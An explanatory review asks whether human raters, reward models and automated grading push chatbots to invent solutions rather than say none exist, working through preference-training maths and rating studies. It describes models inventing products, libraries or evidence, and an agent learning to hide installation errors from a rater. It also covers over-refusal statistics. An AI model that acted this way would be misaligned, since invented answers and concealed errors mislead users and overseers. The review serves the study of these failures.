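# Do human raters and reward models mark down answers that say no solution exists?

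## What a "no solution exists" answer is, and how ratings become rewards

Companies that build chatbots tune them partly on human ratings. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A training program then adjusts the language model that writes the chatbot's text so that it produces more answers like the ones people picked. Sometimes the correct answer is disappointing, for example that an equation has no solution, that no product has a certain feature, or that nobody can do a task. If people rate such answers below ones that look complete, the training may teach models to offer solutions that do not exist.

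In one case from a simulated shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopper asks a store's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, a picture about 8,000 pixels wide. None of them does, and only the chatbot has the product sheet. The chatbot could reply in at least six ways.

| Kind of reply | What the chatbot might write | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
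| No-solution answer | "None of these three has 8K." | One of the three has 8K |
| Abstention | "I don't know which of them has 8K." | The chatbot does know |
| Hedge | "Possibly the second one, but I'm not sure." | Little: the doubt protects it |
| Incapacity report | "I can't open the product sheet from here." | The chatbot has the sheet |
| Policy refusal | "For legal reasons I can't give buying advice." | No such legal reason exists |
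| Solution-shaped output | "The second one has 8K and would suit you well." | The second one lacks 8K, as it does here |

A no-solution answer is a claim about the televisions, so anyone with the sheet can check it, just as they could check "the second one has 8K". A chatbot that has read the sheet can give that answer with certainty, whereas it abstains by saying that it doesn't know. Which answer is right depends on the sheet. Liang and colleagues sometimes left a feature unspecified on theirs, and in those cases "I can't tell" is correct, while "none of them has it" goes beyond the evidence.

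An answer can combine these forms. For example, "I don't think any of them has 8K" is a no-solution answer in hedged wording. If a rater (a person who compares or scores answers, either a paid annotator or a user who votes) marks it down, we can't tell from the label alone whether they objected to "I don't think" or to the lack of an 8K television.

This matters because much of the research on raters' preferences concerns doubt and refusal, which bears only indirectly on no-solution answers. Disliking "possibly, but I'm not sure" gives a rater no reason to dislike a flat "none of them", and a rater who resents a chatbot citing its rules may be content to hear a fact. Still, every negative reply in the table leaves the shopper without a television to buy. If raters mark down the missing result itself, then their dislike of refusals is some evidence that they also dislike true reports of impossibility.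 Better evidence would come from pairs in which the "no" is true, confident and complete, and the rival answer is confident but false and incomplete.

### Where researchers draw the lines

Published categories rarely match the table, so a figure for "refusals" or "abstentions" can blend several of its rows. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer, which includes admitting ignorance, refuting the question, and declining because of possible harm. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, uses a similarly broad definition. It counts a reply as an abstention if it voices uncertainty, adds caveats or points out what in the question has no answer. These definitions suit research on whether models hold back when they should, but they are less useful for finding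 out whether people dislike being told "no" as such.

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals from public training data into the two groups of their title. The split corresponds fairly well to incapacity reports and policy refusals, with one awkward exception. They file "invalid premise" under "cannot", beside refusals from models that lack the means to draw a picture. A chatbot that correctly points out a contradiction in a question therefore lands in the same group as a chatbot without an image tool, although the contradiction would defeat any speaker and the missing tool defeats only one.

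A newer scheme, from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), sorts refusals by whether the model cites its capacity, its policies, the ethics of the request, or no reason. The study sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Such prompts rarely lead to true reports of impossibility, and the scheme has no category for them. Its account of blame is still useful. A refusal that cites inability places responsibility on the speaker, one that cites rules places it on an outside authority, and one that cites morality places it on the person who asked. A no-solution answer blames none of these, because the problem is with the televisions. That might make it easier to accept than a refusal, but this is a guess until someone tests both with raters.

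Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, come closest to the distinction that matters here. They separate problems that nobody can solve, because the conditions contradict each other, from problems that are only too hard for a particular model, and they train models to tag the two differently. They criticize earlier work for conflating the two, and say that models often mistake an unsolvable problem for a hard one and answer it anyway.

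### A "no" as a correction

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between the attitudes people take to questions. Rosa (2025), in *Rejecting the Question*, argues that besides believing something, disbelieving it or being undecided, a person can reject the question, which means treating it as if none of its direct answers were true. For example, a person can reject the question of how bananas fly, because bananas don't fly. Someone may be undecided about whether Arnold Schwarzenegger likes porridge, because there is a fact they don't know. But they can reject the question of whether Alice of *Alice in Wonderland* likes it, because Carroll never settled the point and there is nothing to find out. The abstaining chatbot resembles the person undecided about Schwarzenegger. The chatbot that replies "none of them" gives a definite answer, which rejects the shopper's assumption that one of the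 sets qualifies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the standard vocabulary for such assumptions. A question presupposes a statement if it can have a true answer only when that statement is true. An answer that denies the presupposition is called "corrective", and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer. The entry's example is the question of whether Jones lives in Italy, in Spain or in Germany. If this is read as a choice among three countries, it presupposes that one of them is right, so "none of those" is a corrective answer. The question can also be read as yes-or-no, in which case "no" is a direct answer.

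Likewise, a shopper who asks "Which of these televisions has 8K?" expects a name, so answering "none" corrects the shopper, whereas "Do any of these televisions have 8K?" can be answered with a plain "no". Both answers give the same information, but a rater who has just read "which" may also expect a name, so the wording of a prompt could shift the ratings.

Correcting a false premise is therefore closely related to answering that no solution exists. A false-premise question contains an error, as when someone asks why the second television's 8K picture flickers when its picture is 4K. Models still miss many such errors. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote queries around roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, at five levels of insistence from a neutral enquiry to a demand for an article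 with citations. They tested models in wide use in December 2025. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, left 26 to 42 percent of the false claims unchallenged on average, and 37 to 70 percent at the most insistent level. The researchers read 240 of the failures and found invented evidence in about 12 percent, almost all of it where the user had demanded a piece of writing.

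In that last detail, the models seem to produce something that looks like a solution when asked for one. But the insistent queries both state the false belief more firmly and ask for a finished product, so the figures cannot separate agreement with the user from a tendency to produce whatever is requested. A shopper who asks for 8K may have no strong belief for the chatbot to agree with. The study also counts what models wrote, and no rater compared replies, so it cannot show by itself that ratings cause this behavior.

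### From choices to scores

Ratings enter the training after a language model has learned to predict text and has been trained on example conversations. Developers then collect a preference dataset. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes each entry as a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. Usually language models write the answers and people supply the labels, but an AI judge, a general language model prompted to compare answers, can replace the people, as it did in the television experiment.

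Movva and colleagues point out that such datasets can only measure a preference between things that differ within a pair of answers. If both answers to the 8K question name a television, or both say "none", the label doesn't show how raters feel about "none". For their own analysis of seven datasets, they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, which would include many clear cases of "no solution".

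Raters label only a limited number of answers, and training needs scores for many more. So the developers fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The usual link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

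When the two answers have equal rewards, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above the other's. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change any prediction.

The formula also converts votes back into a reward gap. The probability of preferring A divided by the probability of preferring B equals exp(rA − rB), so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 raters in 100 prefer a reply that names a television to the true "none of them", the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41 in favour of the false reply. A 75:25 split would give a gap of 1.10, and a 90:10 split would give 2.20.

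The training program finds these gaps through repeated small adjustments to the reward model. For every labelled pair, it computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula currently assigns to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to reduce the average over all pairs. With a 60:40 split, the average is lowest when the formula assigns 60 percent to the majority's choice, which happens at a gap of 0.41.

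Converting ratings into rewards loses information in two ways. First, the formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale, so the gap is 0.41 whether all the raters were nearly indifferent or 40 of them had looked at the product sheet and 60 had not. Second, the reward model has to score answers that no rater saw, and it can do so only from features of the text. If the replies that named a television also tended to be longer and more confident, the model may learn to reward length or confidence, even on questions unrelated to shopping.

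### From scores to behaviour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this process would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise, on average, is

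r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, πref(y|x) is the starting model's probability, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. An answer that has become far more likely than it was at the start costs more, and a large β makes the cost steeper.

This objective has an exact optimum, found by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose the starting model correctly replies "none" to the televisions question 90 percent of the time and names a set 10 percent of the time, and the reward gap is the 0.41 that came from a 60:40 vote. With β at 1, the odds of naming a set rise by a factor of 1.5, from 1:9 to 1:6, and the false reply goes from 10 percent to about 14 percent.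 With β at 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the false reply goes to about 86 percent.

These values of β are illustrations, and real training only approximates the optimum. Even so, the example shows that if a kind of answer has a win rate of 60 percent, meaning raters chose it in 60 percent of comparisons, the tuned model won't necessarily give it 60 percent of the time. The model's behavior could barely change, or it could reverse. Even careful measurements of raters' preferences don't establish how large the effect on models is.

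Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that skips the reward model. It turns the optimum just described the other way round. If the best model for a given reward has a known form, then any model can be read as the best one for some reward, namely β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only gaps, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss that the program can compute from the labelled pairs directly:

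−log σ( β log(π(yw|x)/πref(yw|x)) − β log(π(yl|x)/πref(yl|x)) )

Here yw is the answer the rater chose, yl is the one the rater rejected, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the Bradley-Terry curve again. The loss falls as the chosen answer's probability, measured relative to the starting model, rises compared with the rejected answer's.

In ordinary DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and generates no new text during training. A model trained with RLHF keeps generating new text, and can produce phrasings that the reward model scores highly but no rater has judged. RLHF can therefore teach a model to invent a television because the reward model scored such an answer too highly. Under DPO, the pressure to invent one comes from the labels and whatever the model generalises from them.

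### Tuning against an answer key

Preference training is seldom the last stage. Kirichenko and colleagues say that models typically train on example conversations, then on human feedback, and more recently also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Tülu 3 models, for example, went through DPO and then RLVR, and their makers released a copy from each stage.

RLVR keeps the loop of writing, scoring and adjusting but replaces the reward model with a program that marks answers against a key or a set of tests. No rater takes part, and how pleasant an answer is to read doesn't affect its score. In Peng and colleagues' scheme, a correct solution to a solvable problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each reward is compared with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25,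 so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely.

A program can also verify that a problem has no solution. One of Peng and colleagues' puzzles asks for arithmetic that turns four numbers into 24. This is impossible with four ones, and a computer can prove it by trying every expression. So their scheme gives 1 point for correctly labeling a problem unsolvable and subtracts half a point for labeling a solvable problem unsolvable. They note that earlier reasoning datasets consist mainly of solvable problems. If an answer key has no entry for "unsolvable", a correct "no solution" answer can earn no reward, regardless of what raters would have thought of it.

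A model that names a television when none qualifies may have learned the habit from raters or from an answer key, or it may have had the habit before either kind of tuning began. Tracing it to raters requires evidence on three points. The first is which answer raters choose when one is a true, confident "none" and the other names something. The second is what reward models learn from those choices, which may be to favor long or confident answers more than to mark down "no". The third is how training uses the resulting scores, since the same 60:40 vote can leave a model almost unchanged or reverse its answer.

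## Three explanations for why models offer solutions that do not exist

Three explanations could account for a chatbot naming an 8K television when the store has none. Raters may like answers that look finished and reward them. Or they may judge answers sensibly, but the dataset or the training procedure loses information from their judgments. Or ratings may matter little, because automatic grading on problems that all have answers teaches the same behavior without them. Better-informed raters would help if the first explanation is right but would do almost nothing if the third is.

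### Raters reward the look of help

DeVilling (2025) takes this view in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that raters comparing two answers usually take "better" to mean more helpful, more comprehensive and more polished, and mark down answers that refuse, admit doubt or offer little. A model trained on their choices therefore learns to assert things. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true as long as the audience is impressed. A chatbot can be a bullshitter in this sense without intending to deceive, if its reward depends on the impression an answer makes.

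In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks for Python code using a "hypothetical" library called FastJSON. The model writes the code and adds that the library is much faster than the standard one, although DeVilling says it doesn't exist. Most of the essay's argument is about models that answer without the knowledge they need, such as a chatbot that gives the time in Tokyo without access to a clock. DeVilling also asserts what raters prefer without measuring it, so he still needs to explain why a rater would believe an invented answer.

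Part of that account is that a proposed solution is easier to check than a claim that none exists. Suppose a prompt asks for two whole numbers whose squares add up to 1,003. One chatbot offers 18 and 26, and another replies that no such numbers exist. A rater can see that the first reply has the right form and, with a calculator, that the squares add up to 1,000. To confirm the second reply, the rater has to rule out every pair, which takes about two dozen trials. If the prompt asks for a product or a published paper instead, the search may have no obvious end.

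This asymmetry doesn't always favor the invented solution. A rater who does the arithmetic rejects 18 and 26 within seconds. A correct "none" is at a disadvantage when the rater skips the check, or when the proposed solution is also hard to check, like a claim about a television whose product sheet the rater can't see. The invented answer then looks complete, while "none" looks like giving up early. But "none" can be nearly as quick to check as "18 and 26" if it comes with a short proof. For example, every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so the sum of two squares leaves 0, 1 or 2, but 1,003 leaves 3.

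Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, study a related problem with a formal model of expert advice. A decision maker asks an expert a question. The expert may or may not be competent, and the question may or may not be answerable. Only a competent expert with an answerable question learns the answer, and all experts mainly want to look competent. If nobody checks anything, uninformed experts can bluff safely, so they don't admit that they don't know. Checking whether the expert's answer was correct doesn't fix this, because a wrong guess only reveals that the expert lacked the answer. Saying "I don't know" would have revealed the same thing, and a guess might have been right.

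In the model, experts are more willing to abstain if the decision maker learns afterwards whether the question had an answer. Competent experts know when it had none, so they can safely abstain, while a bluffer risks exposure. Abstaining differs from saying that no solution exists, but a competent expert's abstention rests on a fact about the question, much as a no-solution answer does. If raters resemble this decision maker, marking each proposed solution right or wrong won't be enough to encourage correct no-solution answers. Raters would also need to know which problems were solvable.

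Liang and colleagues argue that even raters who care only about results have to guess what the results will be. The shopper rates the chatbot before the television arrives, so the rating reflects the outcome the shopper expects, which they call the "foresight value". That expectation depends on the shopper's beliefs, which come partly from the chatbot.

Liang and colleagues score the real outcome of a purchase as −1 if it lacks the required feature and 1 if it has the feature, or less if a cheaper set would have done. Buying nothing scores 0. If the chatbot says "none of these has 8K", the shopper buys nothing and expects 0. Suppose the chatbot instead says the second set has 8K, and the shopper believes it with probability p and sees no cheaper candidate. The expected value is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is above 0 whenever p is above one half. The actual value is −1, because the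 set lacks 8K. A shopper with no taste for flattery can therefore rate the false answer higher, as long as they think it is more likely true than false. Liang and colleagues call the resulting mixture of invented merits and omitted faults "positive illusion", and propose collecting ratings after evaluators have seen the outcome.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about raters who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI agent tries to install CUDA, a software toolkit for graphics chips, and the rater sees only a log. A failed installation leaves an error in the log unless the agent has added a short command that discards error messages. A rater who finds no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, a log that doesn't mention CUDA looks better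 than one with an error, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. Like an answer that says no solution exists, the error message is true but unwelcome.

The proof compares the agent that looks best to the rater with the agent that really is best. Let J be an agent's average true value and Jobs the average value that the rater infers from the visible part. The two differ by the rater's mistakes:

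Jobs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Here E⁺ and E⁻ are the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates the agent. RLHF maximizes Jobs. Suppose the best-looking agent isn't truly best, and the truly best agent doesn't look best. The best-looking agent then has a higher Jobs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either the overestimates have grown, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the underestimates have shrunk in a way that lowers J, which they call overjustification. An agent is overjustifying if it fills the log with detail nobody wants to prove that it did the work. A chatbot that adds pages of rejected candidates to a correct "none" may be doing the same.

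The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same visible record. Lang and colleagues also extend the argument to DPO. Raters choose based on what they see and believe, and the theorem doesn't assume that they are foolish or dislike bad news. The gap between J_obs and J would disappear if raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. The result therefore supports the claim that ratings reward appearances, but not the claim that people resent being told "no".

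Medicine offers a rough test of whether people resent being told that no solution exists, because doctors often have to tell patients with colds that antibiotics won't help. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied 47,695 rated video visits by adults with conditions for which antibiotics are never appropriate. Patients gave five stars after 92.4 percent of visits that ended without a prescription, 95.6 percent of those with a non-antibiotic prescription and 97.7 percent of those with an antibiotic. After adjustment for visit length, diagnosis and other differences, the odds of five stars were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic, and 1.55 times as high with another medicine, as with no prescription. The result for other medicines suggests that patients value being prescribed something,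 even if it isn't an antibiotic.

The researchers question whether gaps this small matter when nearly everyone gives five stars. The doctors in their study had also been trained to explain why antibiotics were unnecessary. *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations* found almost no difference among US veterans. Average satisfaction was 67.7 points for those who received an antibiotic and 66.9 for those who didn't. Veterans who had expected one were 4.4 points less satisfied than those who hadn't. These studies are at most evidence of a mild dislike of a correct "no", and the people in them were rating their own doctors.

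### Sensible raters, misleading data

Tuned models could invent solutions even if no rater ever preferred an invented one. Suppose a preference dataset contains 100 answers saying "this cannot be done", each paired with an attempt at the task. Perfect raters would choose the attempt in the 90 pairs where the task was possible and the attempt succeeds, and "this cannot be done" in the 10 pairs where the task was impossible.

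Now suppose the reward model recognizes the wording but can't tell possible tasks from impossible ones. It can learn only that this kind of answer loses 90 of 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap is ln 9, about 2.2, in favor of the attempt. The reward model applies that gap to every pair, including the 10 in which the raters chose the other way. With the penalty weight β at 1, RLHF would divide the odds of "this cannot be done" by nine. If the starting model gave that correct answer to an impossible task 90 percent of the time, the tuned model would give it 50 percent of the time.

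The direction of the error depends on the mix of data. If 50 of the 100 "no" answers were wrong, the gap would be zero. If only 10 were wrong, the gap would be 2.2 in the opposite direction, and the tuned model would start calling possible tasks impossible. The age of a dataset could therefore matter. If early chatbots often said they couldn't do tasks that they could have done, a reward model trained on labels of their answers would mark down a later model's correct reports that a task is impossible. A reward model that can work out whether a task is possible avoids the error, so if this explanation is right, more capable reward models should show less of it.

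*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats such cases more generally. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's preferences but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example above, the hidden context is whether the task can be done. The paper shows that ordinary preference learning averages over these contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how highly it ranks, which reflects little of how much is at stake. In one of the paper's examples, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, and preference learning gives them too little weight. By the same logic, it may give someone who would waste a month on a false solution little more weight than someone who would waste a minute on a false "no".

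Defenders of raters can also point to experiments on advice, which contradict the common belief that people want false certainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events, mostly sports results. The advice on games came from betting markets and was always good. The researchers separately varied how confident the advisor sounded and how certain the advice was. Some advisors began with "I am not sure", while others confidently gave the Chicago Cubs a 57 percent chance of winning, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

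Participants gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were not sure, but not to advice that came as a percentage, a range of scores or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win. "Probably" was an exception, and did worse than a flat prediction. In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisors. According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post that quotes the detailed results, 82.4 percent chose the second advisor when that advisor gave an approximate percentage, compared with 16.2 percent when that advisor gave a flat prediction.

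A larger follow-up by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, covered 12 studies and 17,615 participants. Each participant made a forecast, then saw an advisor's best guess with or without a range around it. In all but one study, people leaned towards following the advice more when it included the range, though not every difference was statistically significant. The paper also cites contrary research in which people prefer overconfident advisors, at least when they can't easily find out who was accurate. Raters of chatbot answers often can't easily check accuracy either.

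These experiments weaken the claim that people dislike doubt in general, but they tested hedging in forecasts, and no advisor told participants that what they wanted didn't exist. Participants also earned more for accurate forecasts, which gave them a reason to value honest odds. The most relevant finding for no-solution answers may be that delivery and content have separate effects. Raters might accept "There is no 8K set here" but mark down "I'm not sure, but I don't think there is one."

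A more radical defense of raters is that many labels don't record preferences at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts labels into four kinds: genuine preferences; "non-attitudes", where the rater had no view but had to enter something; preferences constructed on the spot from whatever stood out; and artifacts of the task, such as misreadings. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings out of 100, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items, the same person gave the two items scores at least 15 points apart.

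Random labels alone can't explain why models invent solutions, because they pull every win rate towards 50 percent. If raters truly favor a correct "none" by 80 to 20 but half the labels are coin flips, the recorded split is 65 to 35, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62 without changing sign. Labeling errors can reverse the preference only if they are skewed in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found a skew in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, where less consistent raters were more permissive. Removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. This isn't direct evidence about "none exists" answers, and the researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

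Their remarks on the word "helpful" are more relevant to no-solution answers. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A true answer such as "none of them has 8K" would score well with the first rater and poorly with the third. Raters who consistently take "helpful" to mean actionable would mark it down without being fooled, and the fault would lie with the instructions.

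If the procedure is at fault, developers may be able to fix it. Lang and colleagues tested a fix on four versions of their toy software problems by building the simulated rater's beliefs into the learning program. The program found the best behavior in three versions, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF had found it in none. In the fourth version, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to determine what the rater wanted. With real people, developers would also have to know what each rater believed.

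### Grading that involves no raters

The third explanation is that a model could learn to invent answers even if no person ever rated its answers. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, starts from the tests developers use to compare models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, any attempt with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues have likewise called for new scoring rules on the main leaderboards.

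Ravikumar distinguishes two effects of such scoring. A leaderboard influences which models developers release but doesn't change the models themselves. When the same problems are used for RLVR training, the scoring changes the model directly. If any attempt in a group is correct, a reply that declined scores below the group's average, so training makes declining less likely, even if declining was appropriate.

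Unlike "I don't know", a no-solution answer can match an answer key, but only if the training set includes unsolvable problems. If every problem has a solution, "no solution exists" is always wrong, and the grading program correctly gives it no credit. This is the extreme case of the base-rate example, with all 100 "no" answers wrong and no raters involved.

Adding a few impossible problems to training may not change much. Suppose 2 percent of the problems are unsolvable and the answer key gives full credit for recognizing them. A model that can't tell which ones are unsolvable, but solves 30 percent of the rest, averages 0.294 points per problem by always attempting a solution and 0.02 by always answering "unsolvable". Training will favor attempts until the model can detect some of the impossible cases. Backus and Little reach a similar conclusion about human experts, who have a stronger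 incentive to guess when most questions are answerable.

Ravikumar also draws on a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that reason consistently, meaning that if they answer one wording of a problem correctly, they also answer its paraphrases correctly. If such a system always answers, it must give wrong answers infinitely often on certain classes of problems, some of them in basic arithmetic. It can avoid this only by computing, at least implicitly, when to reply "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't apply the theorem directly to current models, which may not be consistent in this sense. Still, the theorem suggests that perfect raters wouldn't eliminate invented answers from a system that must always answer.

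This explanation fits mathematics and code best, because answer keys and tests are easiest to write for those subjects. It explains the television example only if a habit learned on equations carries over to shopping advice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human ratings may become less central as automatic grading spreads, but note that developers still rely on them for safety training, personalization and evaluation.

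### Evidence that would separate the explanations

All three explanations could be partly true, since most models go through both preference training and automatic grading. But they lead to different predictions on four questions.

| Question | Raters reward the look of help | Raters judge well, but the data or procedure misleads | Automatic grading does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do raters choose when the "no" is correct? | The false solution, at least when they can't check it | The correct "no", if they have the facts | Either; it matters little |
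| Do reward models copy that choice or enlarge it? | They copy a bias that raters already have | They mark down "no" even where raters chose it | Either; it matters little |
| What does preference training change? | It makes invented solutions more common | It does so when most "no" answers in the data were wrong | Little |
| What remains without raters? | Few invented solutions | Few, unless other training data are also lopsided | Many |

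The most direct test of the first explanation is to see which answers raters choose, but the result will depend on whether they can see the product sheet. If raters with the sheet choose "none of them has 8K" and raters without it choose the invented television, then DeVilling is right about what the ratings reward, and so are those who defend raters by saying that nobody wanted to be misled.

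## What human raters chose when one answer said no

No published study seems to have had raters choose between a correct answer that no solution exists and an invented solution. Researchers have recorded what raters chose when one answer hedged, abstained, said the model couldn't do the task, or refused on policy grounds, but few have checked whether the negative answers in their data were right. Raters marked down all four kinds of reply, by amounts ranging from a few points for a phrase expressing doubt to more than 30 for a refusal. Only some of the reasons for these penalties would apply to a no-solution answer.

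### Words of doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for words of doubt, such as "I think" or "maybe", and for emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain". Words of doubt appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected answers and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones. Since every comparison has one chosen and one rejected answer, an answer with words of doubt won about 47 percent of the time. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95 percent of rejected answers and 2.72 percent of chosen ones, so answers with them won about 48 percent of the time.

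In pairwise comparisons of wording, raters chose answers that expressed doubt 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain answers 9 percent more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but do not favor emphatic certainty.

A reward model trained on the same four datasets showed a much stronger bias than the raters did. The researchers gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each with a reply cut off after its opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings predicts that raters would choose the plain wording about 997 times in 1,000. The raters' 9 percent corresponds to a gap of at most 0.2.

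Part of this difference comes from how the researchers ran the probe. Raters judged whole answers, in which a "perhaps" was one feature among many, while the reward model scored only the opening phrase. The model had also been trained on complete answers, so a reply that breaks off before naming a city was unlike its training data. Emphatic openings also scored 3.21 points below plain ones, although raters only slightly preferred plain answers, which suggests that the model penalized any preamble with no answer after it. Comparing doubtful openings with emphatic ones avoids some of this problem, and the gap is still 2.68 points, far more than the raters' 8 percent would justify. But the probe can't show how much of the penalty would remain for a full answer such as "I think it's Nouakchott".

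The same study compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and a version tuned on example conversations produced more doubtful phrases than emphatic ones, while the version tuned with RLHF did the reverse. LLaMA-2 models shifted in the same direction from base to chat version, though the chat version had both kinds of tuning. This is consistent with a reward model enlarging a small human preference, but the models may have differed in other ways.

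Even the small human preference against doubtful answers may reflect a concern for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023. Under an ordinary prompt, only about 5 percent of the answers indicated how sure the model was. When the prompts asked the models to indicate this, 53 percent of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32 percent of the doubtful ones. If the doubtful answers in the preference datasets were also wrong more often, which nobody checked, raters who cared only about accuracy would have chosen them less often.

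Another of their experiments suggests that this bias wouldn't affect a flat "none of these has 8K". Twenty-five people saw questions about obscure capitals, along with the opening words of a fictional assistant's reply, and decided whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90 percent of the time whether the opening was emphatic or plain, but looked the answer up about 90 percent of the time when the opening expressed doubt. People apparently take a statement with no marker of certainty or doubt to be confident.

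In later versions of the game, new participants saw Marvin's full answers, learned the outcome each time, and gained a point for relying on a correct answer or lost one for relying on a wrong answer. One group saw five emphatic but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and relied on them 73 percent of the time. In the later rounds, when Marvin's wording matched his accuracy, this group made the right decision only 86 percent of the time. Another group, which had first seen five correct answers in doubtful wording, made the right decision in 98 percent of the later rounds. Early overconfident answers therefore harmed later decisions more than early underconfident ones did. A rater who never learns the outcome has no chance to notice that an answer was overconfident.

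### How the setting changes the preference

A search for set phrases finds only the kinds of doubt researchers thought to look for. Movva and colleagues instead used a program to find how paired answers differ, then tested which differences predicted the raters' choices.

Their method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and style. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to represent how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to summarize this difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for any pair, and to reconstruct it from them. Because there are so few features, each one tends to capture a recognizable difference, such as bullet points versus paragraphs. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description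 of it, such as "refuses user's request". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match the feature's values.

They then fit a regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The coefficients α, β and γ are estimated from the data. Refusals are usually short and raters often like long answers, so without ℓ a preference for length could look like a dislike of refusals. The researchers convert the result into the percentage-point change in an answer's win rate when it has the feature and the other answer, of equal length, doesn't.

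| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Answers without redirecting, deferring or challenging the premise | +1 |
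| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Chatbot Arena | Claims it can generate images instead of saying it can't | −3 |

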